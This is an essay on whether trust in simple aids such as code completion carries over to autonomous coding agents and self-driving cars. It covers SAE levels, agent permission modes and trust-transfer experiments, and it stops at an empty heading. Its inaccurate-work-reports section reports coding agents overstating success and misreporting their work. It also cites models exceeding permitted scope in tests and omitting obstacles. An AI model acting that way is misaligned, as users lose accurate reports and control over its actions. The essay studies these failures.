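# How trust in simple assistive tools carries over to more autonomous systems

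## Trust, reliance and autonomy: the terms and the argument

Good experience with a simple automated aid may lead people to rely on a more autonomous system as if that experience applied to it. Suppose a programmer has used code completion for a year. The tool proposes a few lines at the cursor, and she accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. She has accepted hundreds of proposals, and few caused problems. She then asks an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, to move the whole project to a new database. The agent edits forty files and runs a series of commands. She skims the summary and merges all the changes.

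Her year of using completions may have caused her to skim, but she may instead have been in a hurry, she may trust machines in general, or she may have watched the vendor's launch video. The same uncertainty applies to drivers who go from cruise control to a car that also steers. Resolving it requires being clear about what "trust" means, because researchers use the word for several different things.

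### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems. It defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An agent here is any machine or person that acts on someone's behalf. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting an output, looking away from the road or letting an agent act unchecked. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires about whether a person believes a system will do a given task well, and they measure reliance by observing what the person does.

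Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect trust to reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or feel so sure of her own skill that she does the job by hand. A tired driver may look away from the road even in a car he does not trust. So looking away from the road is poor evidence of trust, and a high trust score on a questionnaire does not show that a driver stopped watching the road.

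In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) add a step at the start of the chain, the trustworthiness that people perceive in a system, which may differ from its actual trustworthiness. They also report an objection from some philosophers that genuine trust requires a trustee with motives such as goodwill, so people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair but cannot trust it. The objection has little force against trust in the narrow sense of an expectation about performance. Everett and colleagues call this performance trust and distinguish it from moral trust, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. The programmer's confidence that the database will still work on Monday is performance trust.

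### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below it. They give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

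A person's trust can be well calibrated for one function and badly calibrated for a related one. Suppose a completion tool is right nine times in ten and an agent completes three in ten large jobs properly. A programmer who expects ninety per cent from both has calibrated trust in the tool but greatly overtrusts the agent. Lee and See would describe her trust as low in functional specificity, meaning that it follows the whole system and ignores differences between its functions and modes. They distinguish this from resolution, which is how finely trust tracks levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what a machine can do produces only a small change in trust.

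Researchers define "calibration" in different ways. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, and two definitions from 1994 already differ. Bauhs and Cooke compared the system's reliability with the user's reliance, which is a behaviour, while Lee and Moray compared the system's capability with the user's trust, which is an attitude. So two experiments can both report good calibration even though they measured different things.

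### Where trust comes from

In 2015, Hoff and Bashir proposed a model with three layers of trust, which *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) summarises and amends. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation in general, and it exists before any contact with the machine. Situational trust depends on the circumstances at a given moment, such as whether the driver is overtaking, whether it is raining and how confident they are in their own driving. Learned trust comes from experience and information.

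The amended version further divides learned trust into initial learned trust, which forms before first use from manuals, media and other people's accounts, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use as the person watches the system succeed or fail. Anything the programmer carried over from code completion would be part of her initial learned trust in the agent, alongside whatever she had read about it. Her experience with the agent begins to replace this initial trust from the first session. A researcher who wants to observe carried-over trust therefore has to do so early, ideally before the person has used the new system.

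### Levels of autonomy

SAE International, an association of engineers, sets out a standard scale for cars in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale sorts features into six levels by how they divide the driving between human and machine.

| Level | What the feature does | What the human must still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
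| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving, supervise and correct |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervise constantly and correct |
| 3 | Drives, within set conditions | Take over on request; looking away is allowed |
| 4 | Drives within set conditions and reaches a safe state without help | Nothing while the feature is on |
| 5 | Drives wherever a typically skilled person could | Nothing while the feature is on |

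Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is Level 1. Using it together with lane centring is Level 2. Driver assistance, in the everyday sense, covers everything up to Level 2. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the scale, places the main divide between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the person is driving, even with their feet off the pedals, but from Level 3 they are not, even if they are in the driver's seat. A Level 3 feature might handle stop-and-go traffic on a freeway and then ask the driver to take over. At Level 4 the person can be asleep when the freeway ends, and the car must still reach a safe condition on its own.

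The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip. It describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever the person actually does. For SAE International, a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver. "More autonomous" means that the human has less to do, which does not necessarily mean that the machine is better. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem.

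Software has no equally settled scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways to grade an agent's autonomy: by its task performance, its role towards the user, or the user's role towards it. The third comes closest to the SAE approach, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises the user's role at each level: an operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, a consultant gives advice, an approver signs off risky steps, and an observer only watches.

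For most purposes, three levels of autonomy are enough: the system suggests, acts after approval, or acts alone. Code completion works at the first level, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work at either of the others. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, while in auto mode a second AI model reviews the actions in the user's place. Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, falls between these levels by default, because it edits files without asking but requests permission to run commands. Another setting approves every action automatically, and Mistral advises using it only in trusted, sandboxed environments, where the agent is isolated from the rest of the machine.

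The comparison with cars is loose, and one of the differences is important. A Level 2 driver corrects a car that is already moving, whereas a programmer reads a completion before it takes effect. In this respect, code completion leaves the human more control than cruise control does. An approval prompt requires attention at a set moment, while a driver must pay attention continuously without being prompted. The level numbers don't correspond either. At Feng and colleagues' fourth level, the user is an approver who still has decisions to make, but a passenger in a Level 4 car has none.

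### Trust transfer and its lookalikes

Trust transfer happens when experience with one task or system changes a person's trust in another. Lee and See describe a plausible mechanism. People often judge by category instead of weighing the evidence case by case, and someone who puts a machine in the wrong category forms distorted expectations of it. The programmer may have categorized her agent as one of the "coding tools that work". At the extreme, a person applies one level of trust to several linked aids, which researchers call system-wide trust. A bad experience with one system can also lower trust in another. Transfer can be warranted if the two systems share whatever made the first one good.

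Four other things can look just like it.

Trust growth is a rise in trust in a system that comes from using that same system. For example, a driver may trust cruise control more after using it for a month. The line between growth and transfer is less clear for software, because the same agent can run with or without approval prompts. If a programmer approves a hundred of an agent's file edits and then stops asking to see them, this report counts that as growth, because she has direct experience of the agent's file edits. Transfer begins when the task changes, for instance when she lets the agent send email because she trusts its file edits.

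Mode confusion is a false belief about which function is active and what the user must still do. For example, a driver might look down at her phone because she thinks the car is steering, when only cruise control is on. She can make this mistake even if her trust in the steering function is well calibrated. Asking her which functions are on would reveal the error.

The first layer of trust in Hoff and Bashir's model is a general disposition to trust machines. If someone would have trusted the agent just as much a year ago, before seeing their first completion, their trust in it did not carry over from the completion tool.

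Belief in advertising is harder to separate from carried trust, because both belong to the same layer and are present at first use. The difference is clear when a buyer who has never used cruise control takes his hands off the wheel because he read in the brochure that the car drives itself. In less clear cases, a questionnaire cannot distinguish the two, but researchers can do so by comparing people who saw the same advertising and differ only in whether they had used the simpler aid.

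### The argument

With the terms fixed, the worry about the programmer becomes an argument in four premises.

1. A good record on the simple aid is weak evidence about the autonomous system.
2. People carry trust from the aid to the system anyway.
3. Carried trust reduces supervision.
4. The failures that matter are ones that supervision would have caught.

Conclusion: good experience with simple aids leads to harm from autonomous systems that people would otherwise have prevented.

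The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the second is false, unsupervised agents and inattentive drivers may be just as dangerous, but the simple aid is not the reason, and a remedy has to address some other cause.

A year of good completions supports the belief that an agent is reliable only to the extent that a reliable agent would be more likely than an unreliable one to produce such a year. The first premise means by "weak evidence" that the two likelihoods are nearly equal, in which case the record should hardly change anyone's mind, however long it is. *Trust in automated vehicles* makes a similar point about drivers, whose experience should be measured by the range of situations they have met. A driver who has seen a car hold its lane only on wide motorway curves is still inexperienced, even after many such curves. The premise would be in doubt if, across many products, the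 makers of the best simple aids also made the most dependable autonomous systems, because people could then use the quality of a maker's simple aids to predict how dependable its autonomous systems would be.

To test the second premise, researchers could give one group a simple aid that works well and another group a poor one or none, then ask both how much they trust the autonomous system before they use it. If the group with the good aid reported equal or lower trust, that would count against the premise. General wariness of autonomous systems would not settle the question, because good experience with a simple aid could still raise trust from a low starting point.

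Lee and See offer a mechanism for the third premise, in which trust and reliance form a loop. People rely on a system they trust, may monitor it less, miss some of its occasional faults, and so trust it more. This reduced checking of a system that has so far worked well is usually called complacency. But the loop applies to trust from any source, while the premise is specifically about trust carried over from a simple aid. The premise would be false if people whose trust had been raised by a simple aid checked the autonomous system as closely as everyone else, or if checking fell equally in both groups, for example because of boredom or time pressure.

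The fourth premise is that an attentive person could have prevented some of the harm. But some failures happen too fast for a driver to react, and others are so hard to find among forty edited files that a careful reviewer would miss them too. Other safeguards, such as automatic braking or software tests, may also stop a failure when nobody is watching. If close supervision made no difference to the harm, losing it would not matter, and it would have been sensible for the programmer to skim the edits.

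## Why a good record on a simple tool may not predict an autonomous one

A programmer who has accepted hundreds of completions knows roughly how often the tool writes a good line of code. That record is some evidence of how well an agent would move her project to a new database, since the move also takes good lines of code. But the agent can fail in ways she had no chance to see with the completion tool. It takes many steps before she looks at any of them. Its mistakes may surface late, and some can't be undone. It also works with files, commands and outside services that the completion tool never touched, and it writes its own account of what it did.

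### More steps between checks

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and that the database job takes 40 steps, all of which must be right. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance of a flawless job is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%, so about one job in three contains a mistake.

Forty code completions with the same error rate would contain a mistake as often as a 40-step agent task, but the programmer reviews each completion before it takes effect. She rejects the bad one, and the next proposal starts from sound code. If the agent makes the same mistake at step 12 and doesn't detect it, the remaining 28 steps build on that mistake.

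Long jobs also magnify small differences in reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 96% chance of a flawless job, so it spoils about one job in 25. At 99% per step, it would spoil about a third. The programmer could hardly tell these two levels of reliability apart from her completions. A tool that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of producing a hundred good completions in a row, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance, so a perfect run is only about two and a half times as likely with the better tool.

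Independence is a strong assumption, because mistakes probably cluster in harder jobs. Suppose that nine jobs in ten are easy and the agent makes no mistakes on them, while on the tenth it gets each step wrong 10% of the time. Its average is still 99% per step, but about 90% of its jobs are now flawless. The total number of mistakes is the same, with about four in each hard job. So 67% may be much too low, and a user may see a long series of flawless jobs before one with several mistakes.

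Self-correction also raises the chance of a flawless result. An agent can run the code it has written, read the error message and fix the line, which a completion tool does not do. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes before it finishes, that chance rises from 67% to 82%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to 96%. Someone who judged the agent by its raw error rate would underestimate it. But an agent can only repair the mistakes it notices, and its tests may not cover the cases its code fails to handle. The programmer checked each completion herself, so she learned nothing about how well the agent finds and repairs its own mistakes.

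### Late and irreversible errors

When a programmer rejects a bad completion, the project is unchanged. She can usually reverse an agent's file edits too, if she kept the earlier versions. But she cannot unsend an email the agent sent, or recover customer records it deleted if there was no backup. She may also not discover a mistake for months, for example if the agent deletes a database column that only the year-end accounts use.

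These differences can be combined in a simple formula. The expected uncaught harm of an action is the chance of an error, times the chance that the user misses it, times the harm it does if she misses it. The numbers below are again only illustrative, and the unit is the harm from one missed error in a completion.

| | Chance of error | Chance of missing it | Cost if missed | Expected uncaught harm |
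|---|---|---|---|---|
| One completion | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| One agent action | 0.02 | 0.7 | 50 | 0.7 |

The agent makes fewer than half as many errors as the completion tool, but its expected harm is 140 times as high. To match the completion tool through accuracy alone, it could make only about one error in 7,000 actions. Closer checking would not close the gap either. If the programmer missed only one agent error in ten, as she does with completions, the expected harm would be 0.1, still 20 times the completion tool's. Making errors reversible would help more. If the agent worked on a disposable copy of the database, and a missed error did 1 unit of harm instead of 50, the expected harm would be 0.014.

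The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, since one of its actions may do the work of many completions. If one action replaced 140 completions, the two tools would do equal harm for the same amount of work. But the programmer knows only the numbers in the first row from experience. She may know well how often completions are wrong and how often she catches them, but have no basis for estimating the 0.7 or the 50, which depend on how closely she checks the agent and what she lets it access.

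Her experience also comes from a narrow set of conditions. A completion appears in a file she already has open, usually in code she understands, and she can ignore the tool wherever she expects it to do badly. An agent works in whatever files the task requires, including old scripts that nobody has read for years.

### Inaccurate work reports

An agent describes its own work to the user, and the description may be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's own records support. From 500 randomly chosen sessions, they kept 435 reports of work on a task, at most one per session. One researcher compared each report with the record of what the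 agent had done up to that point, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57 of them.

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers used a separate set of cases, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, and a few claims fell into more than one. In 69% of the claims, the agent overstated its success, saying that something was finished or working when its records did not establish that. In 13%, it misreported something it had observed, such as the number of files. In 12%, it gave a faulty technical explanation. In 8%, it credited real work or evidence to the wrong thing. For example, it once reported that a new version was running and healthy when the health check had examined the old one.

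One case closely resembles the programmer's database job. A user complained that his program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server, got the same errors, and objected. The agent looked again and found that its new routine discarded every database instruction because each began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but it had no basis for saying that the change worked.

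Code completion cannot fail in this way, because it takes no actions that it could misreport. The nearest equivalent is a comment that misdescribes the code it accompanies. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a participant relied on such a comment. The code was on the screen next to that comment, whereas an agent's user may see only the agent's summary of its actions.

In the formula for uncaught harm, an inaccurate report raises the chance that the user misses an error. A report of "all tasks complete" misleads her when a task is unfinished, which is when she most needs an accurate report. Even a careful user may check the wrong places if she uses the report to decide what to check.

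The 37% figure includes claims that went beyond the evidence but may still have been true, and some of the errors did little damage, such as a wrong count of to-do items. The figure could also be too low, because Yang and colleagues counted a report as free of unfaithful claims when the records could not settle the matter. They offer it only as a description of their sample, which came from developers with public projects who agreed to have their conversations logged. They also built an automatic detector that compares each claim with the agent's records. The detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same underlying model caught 60% when given a one-line request to look for them. Users could therefore check a summary with a detector like this instead of reading everything or taking the summary on trust.

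A new version of an agent can behave better than the last one but report less fully on its work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, these two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Someone who noticed only the better conduct might wrongly expect better reports too.

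### When the more autonomous system is more reliable

A more autonomous system isn't necessarily worse. A company may remove the human only after showing that the machine can manage alone, in which case a high level of autonomy is a sign of quality. Removing the human may also remove a weakness. A Level 4 car, for example, doesn't need a driver to watch the road for hours with almost nothing to do, as a Level 2 car does.

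The best-documented example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By the company's own figures, its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the roughly one in three injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be around three quarters.

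Researchers outside the company reached a similar result with older data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage varied widely by city. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

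These figures show that less human control need not mean more crashes. They leave the first premise intact, because it concerns what a person can infer from a simple aid. Nobody could have worked out Waymo's crash rate from a good year with cruise control; the evidence comes from the miles Waymo's own cars have driven. A driver would likewise be mistaken to infer that a Waymo is unsafe because her own car's lane-keeping system drifts.

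Even Waymo's own miles cover only some conditions. The comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, where the company says it does not yet have enough miles. Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a year later, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had also paused them after similar incidents that May and made corrections, but according to the regulator, the cars kept entering construction zones.

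Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not contradict its injury figures. But those figures would not include a car that drives into a closed work zone and hits nothing. Even for the same company, a record of few injuries on city streets was a poor predictor of this failure on freeways.

Changes to the product also make old evidence less useful. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Waymo responds to such concerns by saying that most of its miles are recent and that it evaluates every new release separately before using it. Both points are reasonable, but by evaluating each release, Waymo in effect accepts that a good past record is not enough to approve a new version.

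Coding agents also change from version to version, for better and for worse. In its safety report, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test with difficult or impossible tasks to see whether a model would go beyond what it was allowed to touch. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also says that Astra fills in routine gaps by itself but waits for the user's answer on consequential decisions. If it does this dependably, it avoids many of the errors that would have cost 50 in the example above. A user who judged it by GPT-5.6 Sol would trust it too little, at least on this point.

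### When an old record is informative

How people actually infer from one task to another is an empirical question, but how far they should depends on how much more likely the first record is if the second system is reliable than if it isn't. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the programmer thinks the agent is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If a year of good completions had a 90% chance of happening with a reliable agent and an 80% chance with an unreliable one, it should raise her confidence in the agent from 50% to 53%. If the second chance were only 30%, her confidence should rise to 75%. The same year of good completions can therefore be very weak or fairly strong evidence about the agent, depending on how closely the two systems are connected.

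A good record on a simple tool is better evidence about a more autonomous one when the two share components. If the same model writes both a code-completion tool's suggestions and an agent's code, a developer's experience with the completions is fair evidence about the quality of the agent's individual lines. If the two products share only a brand, that evidence is much weaker. When a Level 2 driving system uses the radar and braking software of the cruise control before it, a driver has some reason to expect it to keep its distance equally well, but she has learned nothing about how well it steers.

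A good record also predicts performance better under similar conditions. For example, good completions in a small web project are better evidence about an agent's small edits in that project than about its handling of a database migration.

The easiest difference to overlook is how each system can fail. A spotless record is evidence against a kind of failure only if the old system could have failed that way and the user would have noticed. A completion tool can write a wrong line, and the programmer has seen it do so. But it could not delete the wrong table, stop halfway through a job or report a success that had not happened, so the absence of these failures in her year of use is no evidence that an autonomous system will avoid them.

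For her database job, the completions are decent evidence that the agent will write sound code. They are almost no evidence that it will move every record or that its summary will mention any it missed. She would learn more about both by letting the agent migrate a copy of the database and counting the records herself.

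## How trust moves from one task to another: the experiments

The second premise is that people carry trust from one task to another even when their experience doesn't warrant it. The programmer would be doing this if she trusted the agent further than her experience with code completions justifies. The best-controlled evidence comes from experiments in which people see a machine do one task and then say how much they trust it with another.

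### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, recruited 32 people at a university and ran the same experiment in two settings. In one, a real robot picked up household objects or moved around a lab furnished like a studio apartment. In the other, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car, which parked, merged and crossed junctions. Participants first sorted each setting's 12 tasks by category and by how difficult they judged them to be.

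Each person rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they trusted the robot to succeed at three tasks. They then watched the robot attempt two tasks from a single group, and it either succeeded at both or failed at both. The failures were mild, such as the robot missing the object it was reaching for or the car stopping short of the parking space. Afterwards, participants rated the watched tasks and the three test tasks again. One test task matched the watched ones in category and difficulty, one only in category, and one only in difficulty.

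In the household setting, after people watched the robot do one task, their trust in it for another task differed from their trust in it for the watched task by 0.28 points if the two tasks were in the same category and by 1.78 points if they weren't. People who had seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it about equally to pick up a can, but their trust in its ability to cross a room was much less closely tied to what they had seen. The driving setting showed the same pattern.

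The demonstrations also changed trust more within a category than across categories. Soh and colleagues report that the change across categories was still above zero and conclude that some trust transfers even between unlike tasks. This evidence is weaker than it appears because they define change as an absolute value, so random drift in a person's ratings would also produce a change above zero, and no comparison group rated the tasks twice without watching a demonstration in between.

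Scores on a questionnaire about the robot as a whole correlated strongly with trust in tasks like those people had watched (0.93 to 0.94), but less with trust in tasks of another category (0.5 to 0.6). People who reported more past experience with robots also started with more trust in these new robots. Their trust may have carried over from earlier machines, but people who trust robots may also be more likely to seek them out.

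### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Code completion is easier than a database migration, so it matters whether trust carries over to harder tasks as readily as to easier ones. In the driving setting, after people had watched the car succeed, their trust differed by 1.25 points between the watched task and an easier one, and by 2.43 points between the watched task and a harder one. Soh and colleagues conclude that trust carries over more readily to easier tasks. They report the same asymmetry in the household setting, although the printed means show the opposite, with a difference of 2.0 points for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones. These two numbers are probably swapped, since the text and the caption both describe the asymmetry, but the driving figures are safer to use.

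Even those figures can be read another way, because they measure the gap between two ratings after the demonstration, not how much either rating changed. If people trusted the car less with a roundabout than with an empty parking lot from the start, a good demonstration of parking could raise both ratings equally and leave the gap unchanged.

After failures, the pattern seemed to reverse, and distrust carried over more to harder tasks than to easier ones. The result was not statistically significant at the 1% level the researchers used, but one participant gave an understandable reason for it. A robot that could not get around a stationary object, the participant reasoned, would not manage to follow a moving one. If the effect is real, a simple aid's failures would lower trust in a more demanding system more than its successes would raise it.

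### A model of how trust spreads

To predict these ratings, Soh and colleagues built a mathematical model that treats trust as a function over tasks. It gives a person's level of trust in a robot for every task, including tasks the person has never seen the robot attempt, whereas most earlier models gave only one level overall. The model is a Gaussian process, a standard tool for estimating a whole curve from a few observed points, and it works in five steps.

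1. The model places each task at a point in a space, using the words that describe it. "Pick and place a lemon" lands near "pick and place an apple" and far from "lane merge".
2. Every task gets a starting score for how well the person expects the robot to do it, along with some uncertainty.
3. A formula sets how strongly the scores of two tasks are linked. In simplified form it is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. The link is 1 for identical tasks, 0.78 for tasks half a unit apart, 0.37 at one unit and 0.02 at two.
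4. When the person sees a success or a failure, Bayes' rule changes the score of that task, and the other scores change in proportion to their links. If the first success raises the watched task's score by 1, it raises the score of a task half a unit away by 0.78 and of a task two units away by only 0.02.
5. The model converts each score into a level of trust between 0 and 1.

The distance between an easy task and a hard one is the same in both directions, so the links alone can't produce an asymmetry. Soh and colleagues therefore let hard tasks start with lower scores, or gave the model imaginary earlier successes and failures to represent what people had already seen of robots. A success on an easy task then has to overcome a low starting expectation of the hard one. In this model, trust spreads equally in both directions, and the asymmetry comes from people's starting expectations. This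 fits the second reading of the driving figures.

The researchers tested each model on people whose ratings it had not used. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model in which trust never changes was off by an average of 0.25 in the household setting and 0.27 in the driving setting. A model with a single level of trust for all tasks was off by 0.18 and 0.21, and the Gaussian process with imaginary earlier experience was off by 0.16 and 0.18. Letting trust respond to performance therefore improved predictions most, and accounting for similarity between tasks added a smaller improvement. A hybrid that let a neural network adjust the Bayesian update did slightly better still, which suggests that people don't update their trust exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

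The model can also make poor predictions when tasks are described in similar words. After the robot succeeded at navigating around obstacles and failed to pick up a lemon, one version of the model predicted trust of 0.61 that the robot could pick up a banana and 0.83 that it could navigate to the moon.

The second premise depends on how far apart people perceive the simple aid and the autonomous system to be. A programmer who thinks of both as tools that write code sees them as close together, so her trust should spread easily from one to the other. If she thinks of the agent as a contractor with access to her database, she sees them as far apart. Soh and colleagues didn't test such a pair, so their data can't show which view is more common.

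### How much of a belief carries over

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much trust carries over between tasks. They had 240 American adults use what appeared to be one AI assistant for finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, for a total of 7,200 rounds. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

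If someone's belief at the end of one job was 10 points higher, their belief at the start of the next was 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. The pattern can be written as a formula:

new starting belief = baseline + w × (old belief − baseline)

The baseline is what the person would have expected of the new task without the earlier one, and w is the fraction of the gap between the old belief and that baseline that carries over. If w is 0, people start afresh, and if it is 1, they apply the old belief unchanged. Biswas and colleagues' results give a w of about 0.3 to 0.4.

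The researchers also measured how quickly experience corrects a starting belief. Before each job, participants said what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right, and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. From these two responses, the researchers worked out how firmly each person held their starting belief, and so how far Bayes' rule would move it after each result. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would have moved them.

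Suppose a user would normally expect an AI to be right 50% of the time on a new task, but she comes from another task where she ended up believing it was right 90% of the time. With w at 0.3, her starting estimate is 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 62%. The AI is actually right only 30% of the time on the new task, and she sees ten answers, three of them right. Suppose also that her starting belief counts for as much as ten observed answers.

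| | Starting belief | After ten answers, full Bayesian updating | After ten answers, half-rate updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Carry-over, w = 0.3 | 62% | 46% | 54% |
| Carry-over, w = 0.4 | 66% | 48% | 57% |

With w at 0.3, the earlier task adds 12 points to her belief at the start and still adds 9 points after ten answers. By then she overtrusts the AI by 24 points. Without any carry-over, she would still overtrust it by 15 points, because she expected too much of it at first and learned slowly.

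A participant also has an unusually good chance to learn, because she sees the correct answer every time. An agent's user may not get that feedback, and a mistake she hasn't discovered doesn't lower her trust.

The belief people carry over from one task to another also affects their reliance on the AI, though modestly. In Biswas and colleagues' data, people whose belief in the AI was 12 points higher had about 24% higher odds of letting it answer. Someone who would otherwise have let it answer half the time would do so about 55% of the time. People who were more confident in their own ability let the AI answer less often, even when they believed in it equally strongly.

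### Is it experience or temperament?

Someone who readily trusts automation will think well of the AI after the first task and expect much of it on the second, even if no trust carries over. These differences between people were large. For each extra point on a five-point scale of general readiness to trust automation, a person's starting belief was about 8 points higher. Part of w may therefore reflect this disposition rather than the transfer of trust.

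Biswas and colleagues report an analysis that removes stable differences between people by comparing each person only with themselves. The carry-over then falls to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence against the second premise, because each person supplied only two starting beliefs that followed an earlier task. This kind of analysis also tends to underestimate an effect when each belief influences the next, as these do.

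The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task provides a better check, because the researchers controlled the order of the tasks, so a person's temperament could not influence that order. Each extra point of earlier accuracy raised the next starting belief by 0.088 points, so coming from the 90% task instead of the 30% task raised it by about 5 points.

Five points is roughly what a w of 0.3 predicts. Under the assumptions in the table, ten answers at half-rate updating turn a 60-point difference in accuracy into a 15-point difference in belief, and 0.3 of that is 4.5 points. So some of the carry-over probably comes from experience. But the 90% task was always the one with pictures, so something other than its accuracy may have raised expectations.

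### When carrying a belief over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational, since a rational user would reset her beliefs for an unrelated task. But a full reset is rational only if the AI's accuracy on one task doesn't help predict its accuracy on the next. Suppose that, across many AI systems, accuracy varies by the same amount on both tasks, and the two accuracies have a correlation of r. The best linear forecast of an AI's accuracy on the second task is then the average for that task, plus r times the difference between the AI's accuracy on the first task and the average for the first. A user who sets the carry-over weight w at 0.3 is therefore making no mistake if r is 0.3.

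In the experiment, the AI had each of the three accuracies exactly once, so its average accuracy on the remaining two tasks was 45% after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task. Someone who knew the design would therefore have lowered their expectations after a good first task, not just reset them. Outside the laboratory, however, the same model often does related jobs, and a better model tends to be better at many of them.

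*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents an AI's reliability as a function over tasks, as Soh and colleagues' model does with trust. In the 2026 model, reliability drops further where the gaps in the system's knowledge are wider. A user who can't see those gaps may learn the system's average reliability and still rely on it for a task it does badly. If so, w should be high between neighbouring tasks and low between distant ones, so no single value fits every pair.

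To show that people carry too much trust from one task to another, researchers need to compare the correlation people expect between tasks with the actual one. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023) did this with 203 people and trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Each participant repeatedly estimated how many questions in a set of 12 either an AI or another person had answered correctly. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate as the people on each topic, so the two had similar strengths and weaknesses.

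The participants nevertheless expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely linked across topics than a person's. When they learned that a weak AI had done worse than they thought, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though they had underestimated it on mathematics and video games. They learned some of the differences between topics, but their estimates were still too close together after feedback on each of 16 sets. This is better evidence of unwarranted carry-over than Biswas and colleagues' figure, because Kelly and colleagues knew how closely the abilities were actually linked. However, the tasks were all trivia, and the AI models date from before 2023.

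### What people infer from a single answer

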